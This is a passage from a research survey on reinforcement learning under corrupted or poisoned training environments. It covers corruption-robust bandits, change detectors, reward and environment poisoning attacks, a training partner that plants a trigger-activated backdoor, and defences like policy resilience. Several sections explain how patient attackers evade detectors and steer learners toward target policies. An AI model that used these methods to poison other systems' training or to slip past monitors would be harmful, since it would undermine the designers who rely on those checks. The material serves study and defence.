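Wei and colleagues run several learners, each using a different estimate of the total corruption. Suppose the estimates are 128, 256, 512 and so on, and the learners act in about a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the episodes. Each estimate then implies that its learner will encounter no more than 64 units of corruption. If the true total is 300, the first three learners encounter about 150, 75 and 37.5 units, so the first two estimates are too low.

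The algorithm scales each learner's total reward by how often it acted and compares the results. If a learner with a low guess of the corruption earns less than one with a higher guess, by more than chance and its permitted error can explain, the low guess must be wrong, so the algorithm discards the lowest guess and restarts. With high probability, it does not restart while the corruption so far is within the lowest guess. If no comparison fails, even the learners with wrong guesses are earning nearly as much as one with a correct guess, so the wrong guesses do little harm. A failed comparison does not show whether the corruption was malicious, because a broken sensor can cause the failure as easily as an attacker can.

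The bound matches a lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. The √T term comes from ordinary noise, which is present even without an attack, and the C term comes from situations like the two identical-looking arms. The efficient version of this result needs a finite list of states and actions that the learner can treat separately. When the learner has to generalise from features, Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of standard algorithms can have regret of order √(CT), which is about 775 in the same example. They can recover the sum of √T and C in such settings, but in most of these settings their algorithms need an impractical amount of computation.

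### When the changes are real

A learner with low dynamic regret has to detect changes and then discard what it learned before them. Levy and colleagues' algorithm compares an arm's average reward over different periods. If the margins of error around two averages do not overlap, it registers a change and discards the old data.

The algorithm also has to check arms it has stopped using, because one may have improved unnoticed. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pulls, so it starts checks for smaller gaps less often. If some arms are known to be more volatile than others, such as news stories compared with old films, the algorithm resets only the group in which it found a change.

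For ordinary bandits with at most L changes, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order √((L + 1)KT). With two arms, 10,000 rounds and one permanent change, this expression equals 200. If the permanent drop in the earlier table is real, but a learner treats it as corruption and keeps pulling A, the learner loses 0.2 in each of 5,000 rounds, or 1,000 in total. A bound against the uncorrupted environment would not count any of this loss as regret.

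A learner can satisfy these bounds without reacting to every change. With the margins that Levy and colleagues use for 10,000 rounds and two arms, their algorithm would need more than 900 pulls of A to confirm a drop of 0.3. It would therefore miss the 200-round drop and lose 40 if the drop were real. If the drop were fake, the algorithm would be unaffected, but only because the drop was short.

For reinforcement learning with L changes in rewards or transitions, Wei and Luo (2021) proved a bound of order √(LT), which Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues describe as optimal. This framework can cover attacks by counting a corrupted episode as two changes, one when the tampering starts and one when it stops. Sixty scattered corrupted episodes then count as 120 changes, and with T = 10,000, √(LT) is about 1,095, compared with 160 for a learner designed for corruption. A learner that treats each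 brief attack as a new environment has to relearn the old one each time.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) allows both kinds of change at once. The true rewards can change in every round, and an attacker can also falsify what the learner observes, up to a total of C. The paper explains that falsification differs from a change in the rewards because it can depend on the action the learner has just taken, and because it leaves the true rewards unchanged, which are the only ones the regret counts.

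However, the learner must know C in advance, and its regret is measured against the best fixed action, as is usual for adversarial bandits. It can therefore meet the bound while missing short-lived real changes. A bound on dynamic regret under the same budget would be stricter, but it could not remove the loss of 13.3 in the two-arm example, because a budget of 60 is enough to fake the drop.

### Alarms that ignore harmless changes

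Another approach is to monitor the data and raise an alarm only for changes that matter. The standard method, CuSum, requires the distribution f of the data before the change and the distribution g after it. For each observation x, it computes log(g(x)/f(x)), which is positive if x is more likely after the change than before. It adds these values to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

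Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, extend this to machines that change for harmless reasons. A motor's vibrations change when its load changes (a nuisance change) and when a bearing fails (a critical change). There are four distributions: f for a healthy bearing under the old load, fₙ for a healthy bearing under the new load, and g and gₙ for a faulty bearing under each load. For each recent stretch of data, the detector computes

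log [ (likelihood under g or gₙ, whichever is higher) ÷ (highest likelihood under f followed by fₙ) ]

The denominator allows the load to change at any moment in the stretch, or not at all. The ratio stays low if only the load changes, because the healthy explanation still fits well, but rises if the bearing fails, because neither healthy distribution fits. The detector takes the highest ratio over all recent stretches and raises an alarm when it reaches b.

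Lau and Tay prove that, with an alarm threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least ½eᵇ observations, no matter when the load changes. The worst average delay in detecting a fault is at most about b/I, where I is the smallest of the four Kullback–Leibler divergences between the faulty and healthy distributions. Each divergence measures how different two distributions are, as the average evidence per observation. A threshold of 14.5 keeps false alarms to about one in a million observations. At that threshold, the delay is at most about four observations in one of their simulations, where I was 3.34, but it could be 1,450 if I were 0.01.

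They also tested the detector on recordings of real motor bearings. It had a better trade-off between delay and false alarms than the alternatives, but by only one to four observations, because the faults were easy to see. They estimated the four distributions from samples of every condition, including the fault. Designers who vary a training environment on purpose can sample their own changes, but they rarely have samples of a future attack.

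*Separating an Outlier from a Change* (Sargun and Koksal, 2019) does not assume that the distribution after the change is known. Its method relies on the fact that when chance produces an unusual average, the individual results usually follow a predictable distribution. If many rolls of a fair die happen to average 4.5, they most likely include about 35% sixes, 24% fives and steadily fewer of each lower number. If they average 4.5 because half are threes and half are sixes, someone has probably replaced the die.

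The test first checks whether a summary of recent data, such as the average, has crossed a threshold. If so, it measures how far the recent data diverge from the pattern chance would most likely produce. It declares a change if this divergence exceeds a second threshold and otherwise treats the deviation as an outlier. Raising either threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real changes. Sargun and Koksal prove that, for a given average time between false alarms, the test's worst average delay in detecting a change is within a constant factor of the best possible.

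Sargun and Koksal applied the test to monthly returns of US oil companies since 1926. The 12-month average crossed the first threshold seven times, and the test classed two of these episodes as changes. It flagged the 2009 crisis but classed the 1973 oil embargo as a false alarm, which they take as a sign that the method needs tuning.

### What fails when the attacker is patient

An attacker can delay detection by making each observation reveal little about the change. Sargun and Koksal cite a classic result that if false alarms occur on average once every γ observations, any detector's delay is at least about log γ divided by the divergence between the distributions before and after the change. For a shift of size δ in data with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is δ²/2. With γ at one million, a shift of 1 takes at least about 28 observations to detect, and a shift of 0.1 takes at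 least about 2,760.

The smaller attack also does more total tampering before the alarm: 0.1 × 2,760 = 276, compared with 28 for the larger one. But a shift that is too small doesn't change the learner's choices. For instance, lowering the apparent reward of arm A by 0.05 still leaves it looking better than B.

If arm A's average reward is 0.1 higher than arm B's, an attacker can make B look better by lowering A's observed reward by 0.11 each round. Over T = 10,000 rounds, the total change C is 1,100. A learner that always pulls B loses 1,000, which is within the bound √T + C of 1,200, so the bound holds but doesn't rule out this failure. If the tampering starts in the first round, a detector also has no clean data for comparison, as with the steady attacks that Hu and Duan studied.

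A patient attacker can also imitate what a detector ignores. Lau and Tay's detector is provably optimal only if the critical change does not look too much like the nuisance change. As a fault becomes harder to distinguish from a new load, I approaches zero and the delay bound grows without limit. An attacker could evade Sargun and Koksal's test by making the data follow the most likely chance pattern. The version with the delay guarantee raises an alarm for fast, large deviations without the second check, so this disguise works only for slow ones. The guarantee also assumes that every real change exceeds a minimum size, so it does not cover smaller attacks.

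### Environments where reward poisoning cannot succeed cheaply

Some environments limit an attacker even without a detector. The test in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The attacker sees what the learner does, can alter each reward before the learner receives it, and wants the learner to follow a target policy.

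The paper calls an environment attackable if the attacker can make any competent learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode, with total tampering that grows more slowly than T. "Competent" means that the learner's own regret grows more slowly than T. The test looks for altered rewards that satisfy these conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action has a higher long-run value than any other action, by a margin of at least ε.
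- The reward for the target action is unchanged.
- The weights that define the altered rewards stay within a fixed size.

The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero. The second condition keeps the attacker's changes small, because the attacker changes nothing when the learner takes the target action. A competent learner takes other actions less and less often, so the amount of change per episode falls towards zero.

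In a small example, a car can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3, and its learning algorithm models reward as a straight-line function of speed. An attacker wants it to choose speed 2. Since the reward at speed 2 must stay the same, the attacker can only tilt the line around that point. Any tilt makes speed 1 or speed 3 look better, and a flat line makes all three look equal. The largest ε is therefore zero, and the attack cannot succeed with limited changes. An attacker who wanted speed 1 or speed 3 could succeed by tilting the line toward that speed. The simple reward model protects the car from the first attack, but it would also prevent the car from learning that speed 2 was best if that were true.

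The two-arm bandit has no such protection. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B can leave B alone and lower A's apparent reward by 0.2, to 0.4, each time the learner pulls A. If an ordinary learner tries A 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the tampering totals 20 and the learner loses 990 in reward by pulling B in the other rounds.

The bound of √T + C would be 120 here, but it applies to algorithms designed to withstand corruption and assumes that the attacker acts before seeing the learner's choice. Such an attacker has to falsify A's reward in every round, whether or not the learner pulls A, so C is 2,000. To interpret a small corruption budget, one therefore has to know whether it includes every falsified reward or only those that the learner receives.

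In the paper's experiments, the attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the environments that the test classed as attackable, depending on the task. The researchers first had to learn a linear approximation of each task, and the theorem's guarantee applies to that approximation, not to the original task. The result also concerns one exact target policy, so an environment that is safe from an attack aimed at one policy may be vulnerable to an attack aimed at another that is nearly as harmful. The test covers only altered rewards, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who changes the friction of the track.

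## Reinforcement learning experiments that alter the training environment

Research on steering a learner by changing its physical surroundings began as research on teaching. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton, Larson and Jennings, 2010) considers a learner that maximises only its own reward and a teacher that wants it to behave in a particular way. The teacher looks for the smallest change to the environment's dynamics that makes this behaviour the learner's own best choice.

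Xu, Wang and colleagues, including Rabinovich, turned this method into an attack in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021). They kept its central idea, its way of measuring a change, and its test world. They also pointed out that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent.

The test world is a grid that imitates rugged terrain. The agent moves one cell at a time towards a destination and loses a point for every step. Whether a move succeeds depends on the difference in height between the two cells, so anyone who can raise or lower the ground can change the dynamics.

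Suppose a robot can take two routes. The short one has four moves that each succeed 80% of the time, so it takes 5 steps on average. The long one has six moves that each succeed 90% of the time, so it takes about 6.7. Someone then raises one cell on the short route, so that the move into it succeeds only 25% of the time. The short route now takes 7.75 steps on average, and the robot correctly learns to take the long one, which is now quicker. A teacher might raise the cell to keep the robot off a fragile slope, and a saboteur might raise it to waste the robot's time, but the robot's data would be the same in both cases. Once the robot prefers the long route, it also rarely goes near the raised cell, so it gathers little more evidence about the change.

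### When changing the dynamics cannot work

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows when an attacker can make a learner adopt a target policy. The attacker knows the original environment exactly and may alter either the rewards or the transition probabilities. The attack succeeds if, in the altered environment, the target policy's long-run average reward exceeds every other policy's by a margin of at least ε.

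Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state. Checking every other policy would be feasible only in tiny environments. With 100 states and two actions, the result reduces the number of policies to check from about 10³⁰ to 100.

If the attacker can set the reward for every state and action separately, an attack on rewards always exists, because the attacker can lower the reward for each unwanted action until it is worse than the attacker's preferred action by the required margin. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* found that some reward attacks were impossible because it assumes that rewards follow a simple formula, which limits how the attacker can change them.

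An attack that alters only the transitions may be unable to succeed. A policy's long-run average reward is a weighted average of the rewards it collects, and altering the transitions changes the weights but not the rewards. This makes an agent hard to steer when it earns almost the same reward everywhere. If every reward lies between 0.4 and 0.5, for example, no change in the transitions can make one policy's average reward exceed another's by more than 0.1.

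Rakhsha and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a transition attack exists. Their construction does not change the results of the target actions, but makes each unwanted action more likely to lead to the state with the worst prospects. This works if that state is bad enough to outweigh the unwanted action's immediate gain.

The experiment used a chain of four states in which the agent could go left or right, and the target policy was always to go right. Each action had its intended effect 90% of the time. As the required margin rose from 0 to 1, the reward attack required larger changes but remained possible. The transition attack became impossible once the margin passed 0.85.

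In a second experiment, the agent learned by trial and error while the attacker altered its feedback. The researchers measured how often the agent departed from the target policy and how much the attacker changed per step. When the attacker altered only the results of unwanted actions, both measures fell towards zero, for the same reason as in the reward attacks of the previous section. When the attacker also altered the results of target actions, the total amount of change kept growing at a steady rate. The first attack therefore leaves less evidence in the data as it succeeds, and a designer who inspects only the end of training may find an environment that behaves almost exactly as it should.

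In an extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can alter rewards and transitions together, which takes less effort than altering either alone.

### An attacker that responds to the learner

Rakhsha's attacker solves for one altered environment. The attacker in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* instead makes a series of changes and bases each one on what the learner has picked up so far. Xu and colleagues describe this as two Markov decision processes, one inside the other. The inner one is the victim's ordinary task. In the outer one, the attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent:

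- Its state is the victim's current policy together with the changes already made to the environment.
- Its action is a further adjustment to the environment parameters, such as the height of the ground.
- The next state depends on what the victim learns during a fixed period of training in the adjusted environment.
- Its cost measures how far the victim's behaviour and surroundings are from the attacker's ideal, in which the victim follows the target policy in the natural environment.

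The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that also appeared in the work on change detection. If a move naturally succeeds 80% of the time, lowering that to 70% gives a divergence of about 0.03, and lowering it to 25% gives about 0.70. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to prefer slight changes. However, the total weights each divergence by how often the victim makes the move, so a drastic change in a place the victim has stopped visiting adds almost nothing. A low cost means that the victim encounters little that is unusual, but someone who surveyed the terrain might still find large changes.

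An attack's success rate is the percentage of chosen states in which the victim takes the attacker's preferred action. In the terrain world, the attack reached 95%. Two versions of an earlier attack on rewards reached 85% and 40%, and the better one required the attacker to freeze some of the victim's internal value estimates. In a second grid, where the attacker wanted the agent to walk to a different goal, the new attack reached 94%. Some of the changes there were large, such as a 0.79 increase in the probability that a move from one cell would leave the agent standing still.

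The attack also worked on learning algorithms that the attacker had not trained against. Xu and colleagues trained attackers against each of three algorithms and tested each attacker on victims that used the other two. Every attacker passed 80% within 3,000 steps. Their explanation is that the environment determines which policy is best, while the learning algorithm affects only how quickly the agent finds it.

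In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) removed most of the attacker's remaining knowledge. The attacker doesn't know how the victim learns, how the environment works, or how the environment's adjustable parameters affect it. It can only watch the victim's movements and change the parameters. A neural network condenses each recorded run into a short list of numbers, and the attacker compares that list with one for the behaviour it wants.

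One experiment tested the attack in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and aimed to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps without landing. It adjusted the wind once every 80 episodes, and the attack counted as successful when the victim's runs were more than 90% similar to the desired ones. Two of the victims used standard deep learning algorithms for such tasks, DQN and PPO. The DQN victim reached nearly 100% within two adjustments, and the PPO victim passed 90% within three. A victim using a third algorithm, which updates its policy less often, took about ten. The DQN and PPO victims kept hovering when they returned to the natural environment.

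The similarity score comes from the attacker's own network, so it is a less direct measure than a count of failed landings would be. The changes were also "minimal" only in a relative sense, since fully successful attacks in the terrain world moved the ground by 40% to 54% on the paper's scale. A fivefold increase in the penalty for change reduced the deviation only from 45% to 40%, and the attacker then needed 800 episodes of practice instead of 300.

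### Why the changes look ordinary

The altered environments in these experiments resemble natural ones in several ways. LunarLander already has random wind, so a different wind isn't a new kind of condition. The conditions stay fixed between adjustments, which gives the learner a consistent task during that time. The spacecraft's score also correctly reflects what it did in the wind it met.

Changes can also mask one another. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and has a camera that shows which side it is on. If the agent now starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera becomes mirrored, it still sees "left" 70% of the time. It cannot detect either change from its observations until it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

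This attacker responds to the learner, whereas weather does not depend on how well a spacecraft flies. A wind that changed whenever the policy improved would be suspicious, but a learner could not treat it as proof of an attack, because designers also write programs that make training harder as the learner improves.

These experiments do not establish that the attacks would escape notice. In their two attack papers, Xu and colleagues include stealth in the attacker's cost, but they do not run a detector against the attacks, and they assume that the victim carries on as normal throughout. The poisoned spacecraft also never landed, which any observer would see. A change that looks ordinary can still produce visibly abnormal behaviour, and an attacker who has to hide both the change and its effects has fewer options.

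### A training partner that loses on purpose

Other agents are also part of the training environment, and developers often download ready-made ones for their own agents to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) tested what a malicious partner could do using only legal moves.

The partner normally plays to win, but occasionally it pauses for a few steps. If the learner responds with a particular sequence of poor moves, the partner plays badly for a while and lets the learner collect points. The learner comes to respond to the pause with those moves. This is a backdoor, and any later opponent who knows about it can pause to make the learner play badly.

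In the main results Liu and colleagues report, the partner had a 3% probability of inserting a pause, which they describe as corrupting 3% of the data. They tested three Atari games, two learning algorithms, and networks with and without memory. The pause set off the poor moves between 31% and 91% of the time. Networks with memory were more vulnerable, probably because they can better connect the sequence with points that arrive later.

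| Game and learner | How often the trigger worked | Score without triggers | Score with triggers 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN, no memory | 31% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Surround, PPO, with memory | 83% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Boxing, PPO, with memory | 91% | 82.6 | 13.1 |

For Pong with a memory network, the training curves with and without the attack look similar. The evidence on stealth is weaker for Pong with PPO and no memory, where the average training score was 19.4 without an attack and 15.8 with a pause probability of 3%. A designer with a clean run for comparison might have noticed the drop. At a pause probability of 1%, though, the score was 19.3, and the trigger worked 33% of the time, almost as often as at 3% (34%).

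Against an ordinary opponent in Surround, the trained agent produced the harmful sequence only 0.7% of the time, so a normal test would be unlikely to expose the backdoor. Training against a variety of opponents, which designers use to make agents more robust, did not prevent the backdoor. Further training against clean opponents only partly weakened it, a problem the next section discusses.

Honest partners also pause and lose, and one that sometimes lets a beginner win may be a good teacher. Liu and colleagues' partner differs because it loses after one particular response to one particular signal, and a designer who doesn't know the signal would have to search a great many candidates to find it. An easier clue is in the downloaded package's code. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the partner has to track its own score and switch between behaviours, which takes more than a plain neural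 network. Someone who read the code could ask why a Pong player needed those features.

### The changes that designers make

Designers alter the same things in a training environment as attackers do. They vary friction, apply simulated forces to robots and choose practice opponents. Their main methods differ in how they decide which environment the learner trains in next.

**Domain randomisation** draws the environment at random from a range that the designers set in advance. When they vary physical parameters such as mass and friction, researchers also call it dynamics randomisation. If J(π, e) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment e, the learner looks for the policy that maximises

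the average of J(π, e) over environments e drawn from the range

A car trained this way might drive on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.7 in one episode and 0.2 in the next. Its average performance can hide a serious failure in a rare environment, because good results in the other environments offset it.

**Adversarial training** replaces the random draw with an opponent. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

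the lowest value of J(π, e) over all environments e in the permitted set

In a well-known version from 2017, one agent learns the task while a second learns to push it off course with forces of limited strength. As the first agent improves, the second finds new weaknesses, so training concentrates on whatever the policy currently handles worst. This closely resembles the two-level attack, in which a second learning agent also watches the first and disturbs its surroundings. But the second agent here is trained to lower the first agent's reward, while the attacker tries to produce a specific behaviour, even if the reward stays high.

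In **automatic environment design**, a program chooses or builds the environments that will teach the learner most. Xu and colleagues describe an older form of this, environment shaping, which alters the surroundings so that an agent reaches its own best policy sooner. A common modern objective is regret, here the gap between the best score any policy could get in an environment and the current policy's score. The best score is usually unknown, so designers estimate it, for instance from a second agent's results.

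The figures below are invented, but they show how the methods diverge.

| Surface | Car's present score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Ice | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| No friction at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation would use all three surfaces. An adversary that minimised the car's score would choose the frictionless surface, where the car could learn nothing because no policy can steer. Designers therefore have to limit what such an adversary may do. A program that maximised regret would choose ice, because the car has the most to learn there.

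A saboteur who wanted the car to crawl along dry streets would also choose ice. If the car cannot sense the road surface, long training on ice teaches it to brake early everywhere. So the designer's program and the saboteur can choose the same environment at the same point in training. The designer would then move the car to other surfaces, while the saboteur would keep it on ice.

### How well varied training works in 2026

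Most of the methods above date from 2020 or earlier, and their original experiments used different tasks and disturbances. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared them on a common set of tasks and disturbances. Their main comparison covers 14 methods designed for robustness and 6 standard ones, on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained policies with each method, froze them, and tested them under 220 disturbances, such as altered gravity, noisy sensors and delayed actions. They repeated the training with five random seeds and rescaled the results on every task so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference scores.

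The robust methods scored higher on average at every level of disturbance, which suggests that varied training helps. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest quarter of disturbances to 5.1 points under the most severe, where a designer would most want the benefit.

Domain randomisation combined with SAC, a standard algorithm, did best when the dynamics changed, as intended, and also when actions were delayed, which it was not designed for. In general, the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Combined disturbances were harder to handle than single ones, and when Chen and colleagues applied several at once, the strongest robust methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

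Domain randomisation can also produce high scores through unsafe behaviour. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, it performed as well as a method designed for safety, but none of its episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84% of the safer method's. Both methods would have passed a test that measured only whether the drawer opened. The robot had not been attacked; it learned the unwanted behaviour from variation that its designers had introduced.

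Wibowo and colleagues examined agents that keep learning after a change, which is closer to the situation of a learner under attack. They trained agents to find a target in a grid and changed one component of the task after 250 of 400 episodes. When obstacles began to move, DQN's success rate dipped but ended at 91%, compared with 96% before the change, while PPO's ended at 40%, down from 73%. When the researchers instead shifted the agents' view by one cell, PPO did better, ending at 90% to DQN's 61%. Each figure averages only five runs, and results varied considerably between runs. Still, an attacker who could choose which component to alter would have reason to pick the one the learner handles worst.

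In one result from Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, interference with training improved performance. Researchers added random noise to the rewards of PPO agents learning to run in a simulation called HalfCheetah. When tested without noise, these agents scored 6,812, compared with 5,751 for agents trained on clean rewards. All of that noise would count as tampering under a corruption budget, but a learner that filtered it all out would have scored about 16% lower.

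The robustness benchmark has no equivalent test of poisoning. It freezes policies before the disturbances begin, so its scores measure how well a policy copes with strange conditions after training, not whether an attacker could have steered it during training. A policy that had learned to crawl everywhere might even do well under some disturbances, because caution often helps on an unfamiliar surface.

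### The same change for different reasons

Under the taxonomy that Wibowo and colleagues propose, an attack and a benign design choice can fall into the same category. The taxonomy records which component changed and whether the change happened between training and deployment, during learning, or both. One of the studies they classify used records from a real pendulum to update a simulator between rounds of training, and then tested the finished policy on the real device. They list it as a change in transition dynamics that occurs both during learning and at deployment. The LunarLander attack meets the same definition, because the wind changed during training and the finished policy then flew in natural conditions. Both classifications are correct, but the taxonomy doesn't record that the simulator updates brought training closer to deployment while the wind changes took it further away.

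| Method | Who chooses the change | What the change is meant to achieve | Range | Does training resemble deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy teaching | A teacher | A behaviour that the teacher wants | As small as possible | Close, apart from the altered parts |
| Domain randomisation | Designers, then chance | Good average performance | Wide, set in advance | Yes, if the range covers deployment |
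| Adversarial training | A second agent under the designers' control | Good performance in the worst permitted case | Limited by the designers | Partly, because real conditions are usually milder |
| Automatic environment design | A program under the designers' control | Fast learning or low regret | Whatever the program can build | Only if the designers' options are realistic |
| Environment poisoning | An attacker | A behaviour that the attacker wants | Small where the learner will encounter it | Close, apart from the altered parts |
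| Malicious training partner | Whoever supplied the partner | A hidden response to a trigger | Legal moves in the game | Yes, until someone uses the trigger |

Policy teaching and environment poisoning both use small changes to produce a chosen behaviour, and the main difference is who chooses that behaviour. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is malicious, and may mislead. Domain randomisation deliberately makes large, frequent changes, whereas attackers try to keep theirs small. A learner that accepted small changes and resisted large ones would accept most attacks of this kind and reject much of its useful training.

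The entries in the last column are more informative because they cover the information the learner needs, but they depend on a fact about the future. The car's designers know whether it will drive in Moscow, but the car can't find this out from the test track.

A designed environment, unlike a natural one, can come with a record of what its designers intended. Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the rule that generates the environment, so obstacles that move every step under a fixed rule do not count as a shift. If designers draw friction from a fixed range, each draw is likewise part of the normal task. An attacker who replaces the draws with a long run of icy surfaces has changed the rule. A learner with a record of the intended range can check for this, but it cannot catch an attacker who stays within the range and keeps the usual frequency of each value. Such an attacker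 would have to use timing or a component the record leaves out.

### Simulated attackers and real ones

The attackers in these experiments have advantages that a real attacker might lack, the most important of which is practice. The attacker in *Spiking Pitch Black* starts each practice run with an untrained victim. In the terrain world, learning to attack took about 23 hours of computing, and carrying out the attack took 30 seconds. Someone who wanted to sabotage a car on a physical track could not restart the car's training hundreds of times and would have to practise on a copy. The transfer experiments are only partial evidence that this would work, because they changed the victim's learning algorithm but kept the same simulated world. This work does not test how much less effective an attack becomes when the practice world differs from the real one.

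The simulated attackers also have unusually precise control, since they can set the height of the ground or the strength of the wind to a chosen value and hold it there. A saboteur who makes ice by spreading water on a cold night could not control the conditions as precisely. These papers also measure an attacker's effort as a mathematical distance, which leaves out money, physical access and the risk of arrest. In practice, a large change to an unguarded simulator file might be far easier than a slight change to a fenced track.

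The experiments are also limited in scale. Their environments are a four-state chain, small grids, a two-dimensional lander and Atari games, and Xu and colleagues call their own test domain simplistic. Rakhsha and colleagues needed about 3 seconds to compute the most general transition attack with four states and 157 seconds with a hundred. Realistic driving has far too many states to list. The attacks that use neural networks avoid this calculation but come without a proof that they will succeed.

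In other respects, real attackers may have an easier task. The experiments usually require the attacker to produce one exact behaviour, whereas a real saboteur may be satisfied with any crash. Rakhsha's impossible cases concern a specific policy and margin, so they do not rule out other harmful results. Real attackers also do not need to build anything as elaborate as a second learning agent if developers will download a malicious partner from them. Agents built on language models, which a later section covers, learn in environments made largely of text and software, which outsiders may find easier to change than a test track.

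The experiments also don't help a learner estimate how often attacks occur. The 95% success rate in the terrain world is the share of target states in which an attack worked, given that someone was attacking. The rule for deciding whether to adapt or resist depends on p, the probability that a given change is an attack, and the researchers set p to either 0 or 1 in these experiments.

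## Experiments with defences that do not label the change

A learner that cannot estimate the probability of an attack can still aim to perform well in deployment. Researchers have tried repairing the policy just before deployment, diluting the poison by combining several environments, and training the learner on poisoned data until it performs well despite the poison. None of these approaches requires deciding whether a change was malicious, but each has another requirement, such as clean data from the deployment environment or a good description of the tasks to come.

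### Repairing a policy before deployment

Xu's recovery method, policy resilience, starts after the agent has learned its policy. Xu argues against relying on resistance alone because it can raise costs or lower performance, and because designers would have to guard against every weakness, including those that nobody discovers until an attacker uses them.

The method relies on the fact that the poisoned and natural environments belong to the same family and differ only in their parameters. An agent that already has a model of the family only has to find the parameter values. For example, if the car's software includes the relation between friction and stopping distance, a few hard stops in Moscow are enough to estimate the friction coefficient at about 0.1.

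The preparation stage builds this knowledge during training. A group of similar systems, such as a fleet of cars, shares a server that holds a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. In each round, the server sends the model's parameters θ to every system. System i splits its recent experience into two sets and uses the first to adjust the parameters by one step of size α:

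θᵢ = θ − α∇L(θ; first set)

where L is the model's prediction error. It then tests the adjusted model on the second set and reports the error. The server changes θ to reduce

the average of L(θᵢ; second set) over all the systems

The server therefore selects parameters that predict well after a small adjustment, even if they predict poorly before it. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a program learns a good starting point for further learning.

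Suppose half the cars in the fleet drive on dry asphalt and half on ice. A model fitted to all their data might estimate a friction coefficient of 0.4 and predict a stopping distance of about 25 metres, which is wrong on both surfaces. A meta-learned model may start from the same estimate, but a small amount of new data moves its prediction towards 14 metres on asphalt or 98 metres on ice.

In the diagnosis stage, shortly before deployment, the agent downloads θ, collects a few episodes in the deployment environment and adjusts the model to fit them. In the recovery stage, it uses the adjusted model to generate imagined trajectories (sequences of predicted states) and improves its policy on those.

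How it does so depends on the type of agent. An agent that normally learns without a model estimates the value of an action as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰrₕ + γʰ⁺¹ × (learned value of the state reached)

where the model supplies the h imagined steps. Keeping h small stops the model's errors from accumulating, but gives more weight to the learned value at the end, which the agent initially carries over from poisoned training. With γ = 0.9 and h = 4, that weight is 0.59. An agent that plans with a model instead tries out many sequences of actions in imagination, concentrates on sequences similar to the best 10%, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

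Policy resilience avoids the two-worlds problem because the diagnosis uses observations that differ between the worlds (ice in Moscow, dry asphalt in Singapore). The agent fits its policy to the conditions it finds, so it doesn't need to work out who coated the test track.

### How well the repair worked

Xu tested the method on a 5 × 5 version of the rugged terrain from the previous section, with ten systems sharing a server. When the attacker had poisoned up to eight of the ten systems, the tested agent's performance reached an optimal level within two episodes, or at most 28 moves. When the attacker had poisoned all ten, the agent recovered more slowly and slightly less completely.

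Two simpler versions of the method show what each part contributes. One has no shared server, so the agent builds its model alone. The other keeps the server but combines the systems' updates by ordinary averaging instead of meta-learning.

| Version | One system poisoned | Half poisoned | All poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers slightly less well |
| Server without meta-learning | Recovers | Recovers less well | Fails |
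| No shared server | Fails | Not reported | Not reported |

The results with up to 80% of systems poisoned are less impressive than they sound, because Xu gave all ten systems the same natural terrain and then returned the agent to it for deployment. Even with eight systems poisoned, the other two were sending the server clean information about that terrain. Only the test with all ten poisoned required the model to adjust to terrain that no system had reported, and Xu attributes the weaker result there to this.

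A second experiment used Cartpole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The attacker fixed the pole's length at 0.5 throughout training, and Xu then tested the agent with lengths from 0.1 to 0.9. After ten episodes of recovery, an agent that learned without a model scored close to the maximum of 500. An agent that planned with a model also scored much higher with the full method than without it.

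Recovery without the shared server helped the planning agent somewhat, but left the other agent worse off than if it had kept its poisoned policy. Xu attributes the difference to the second agent being more sensitive to errors in the model.

The attack in the Cartpole test effectively removed variety from the training environment. A designer who had only one pole would have caused the same problem, so the experiment also measures ordinary adaptation. Xu and colleagues claim this as a second use for the method, citing the car trained in Singapore as an example.

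### Attackers who supply useful variety

Xu also considers an agent that meta-learns its own dynamics model, without a server, while an attacker controls its training environment. If the attacker changes the environment many times, the agent trains in many environments from the family and can learn to adjust between them. It then still recovers, though less well than with clean data. If the attacker makes one lasting change, the agent trains in only one environment. A model that fits that environment predicts well without adjustment, so training does not make the model easy to adjust.

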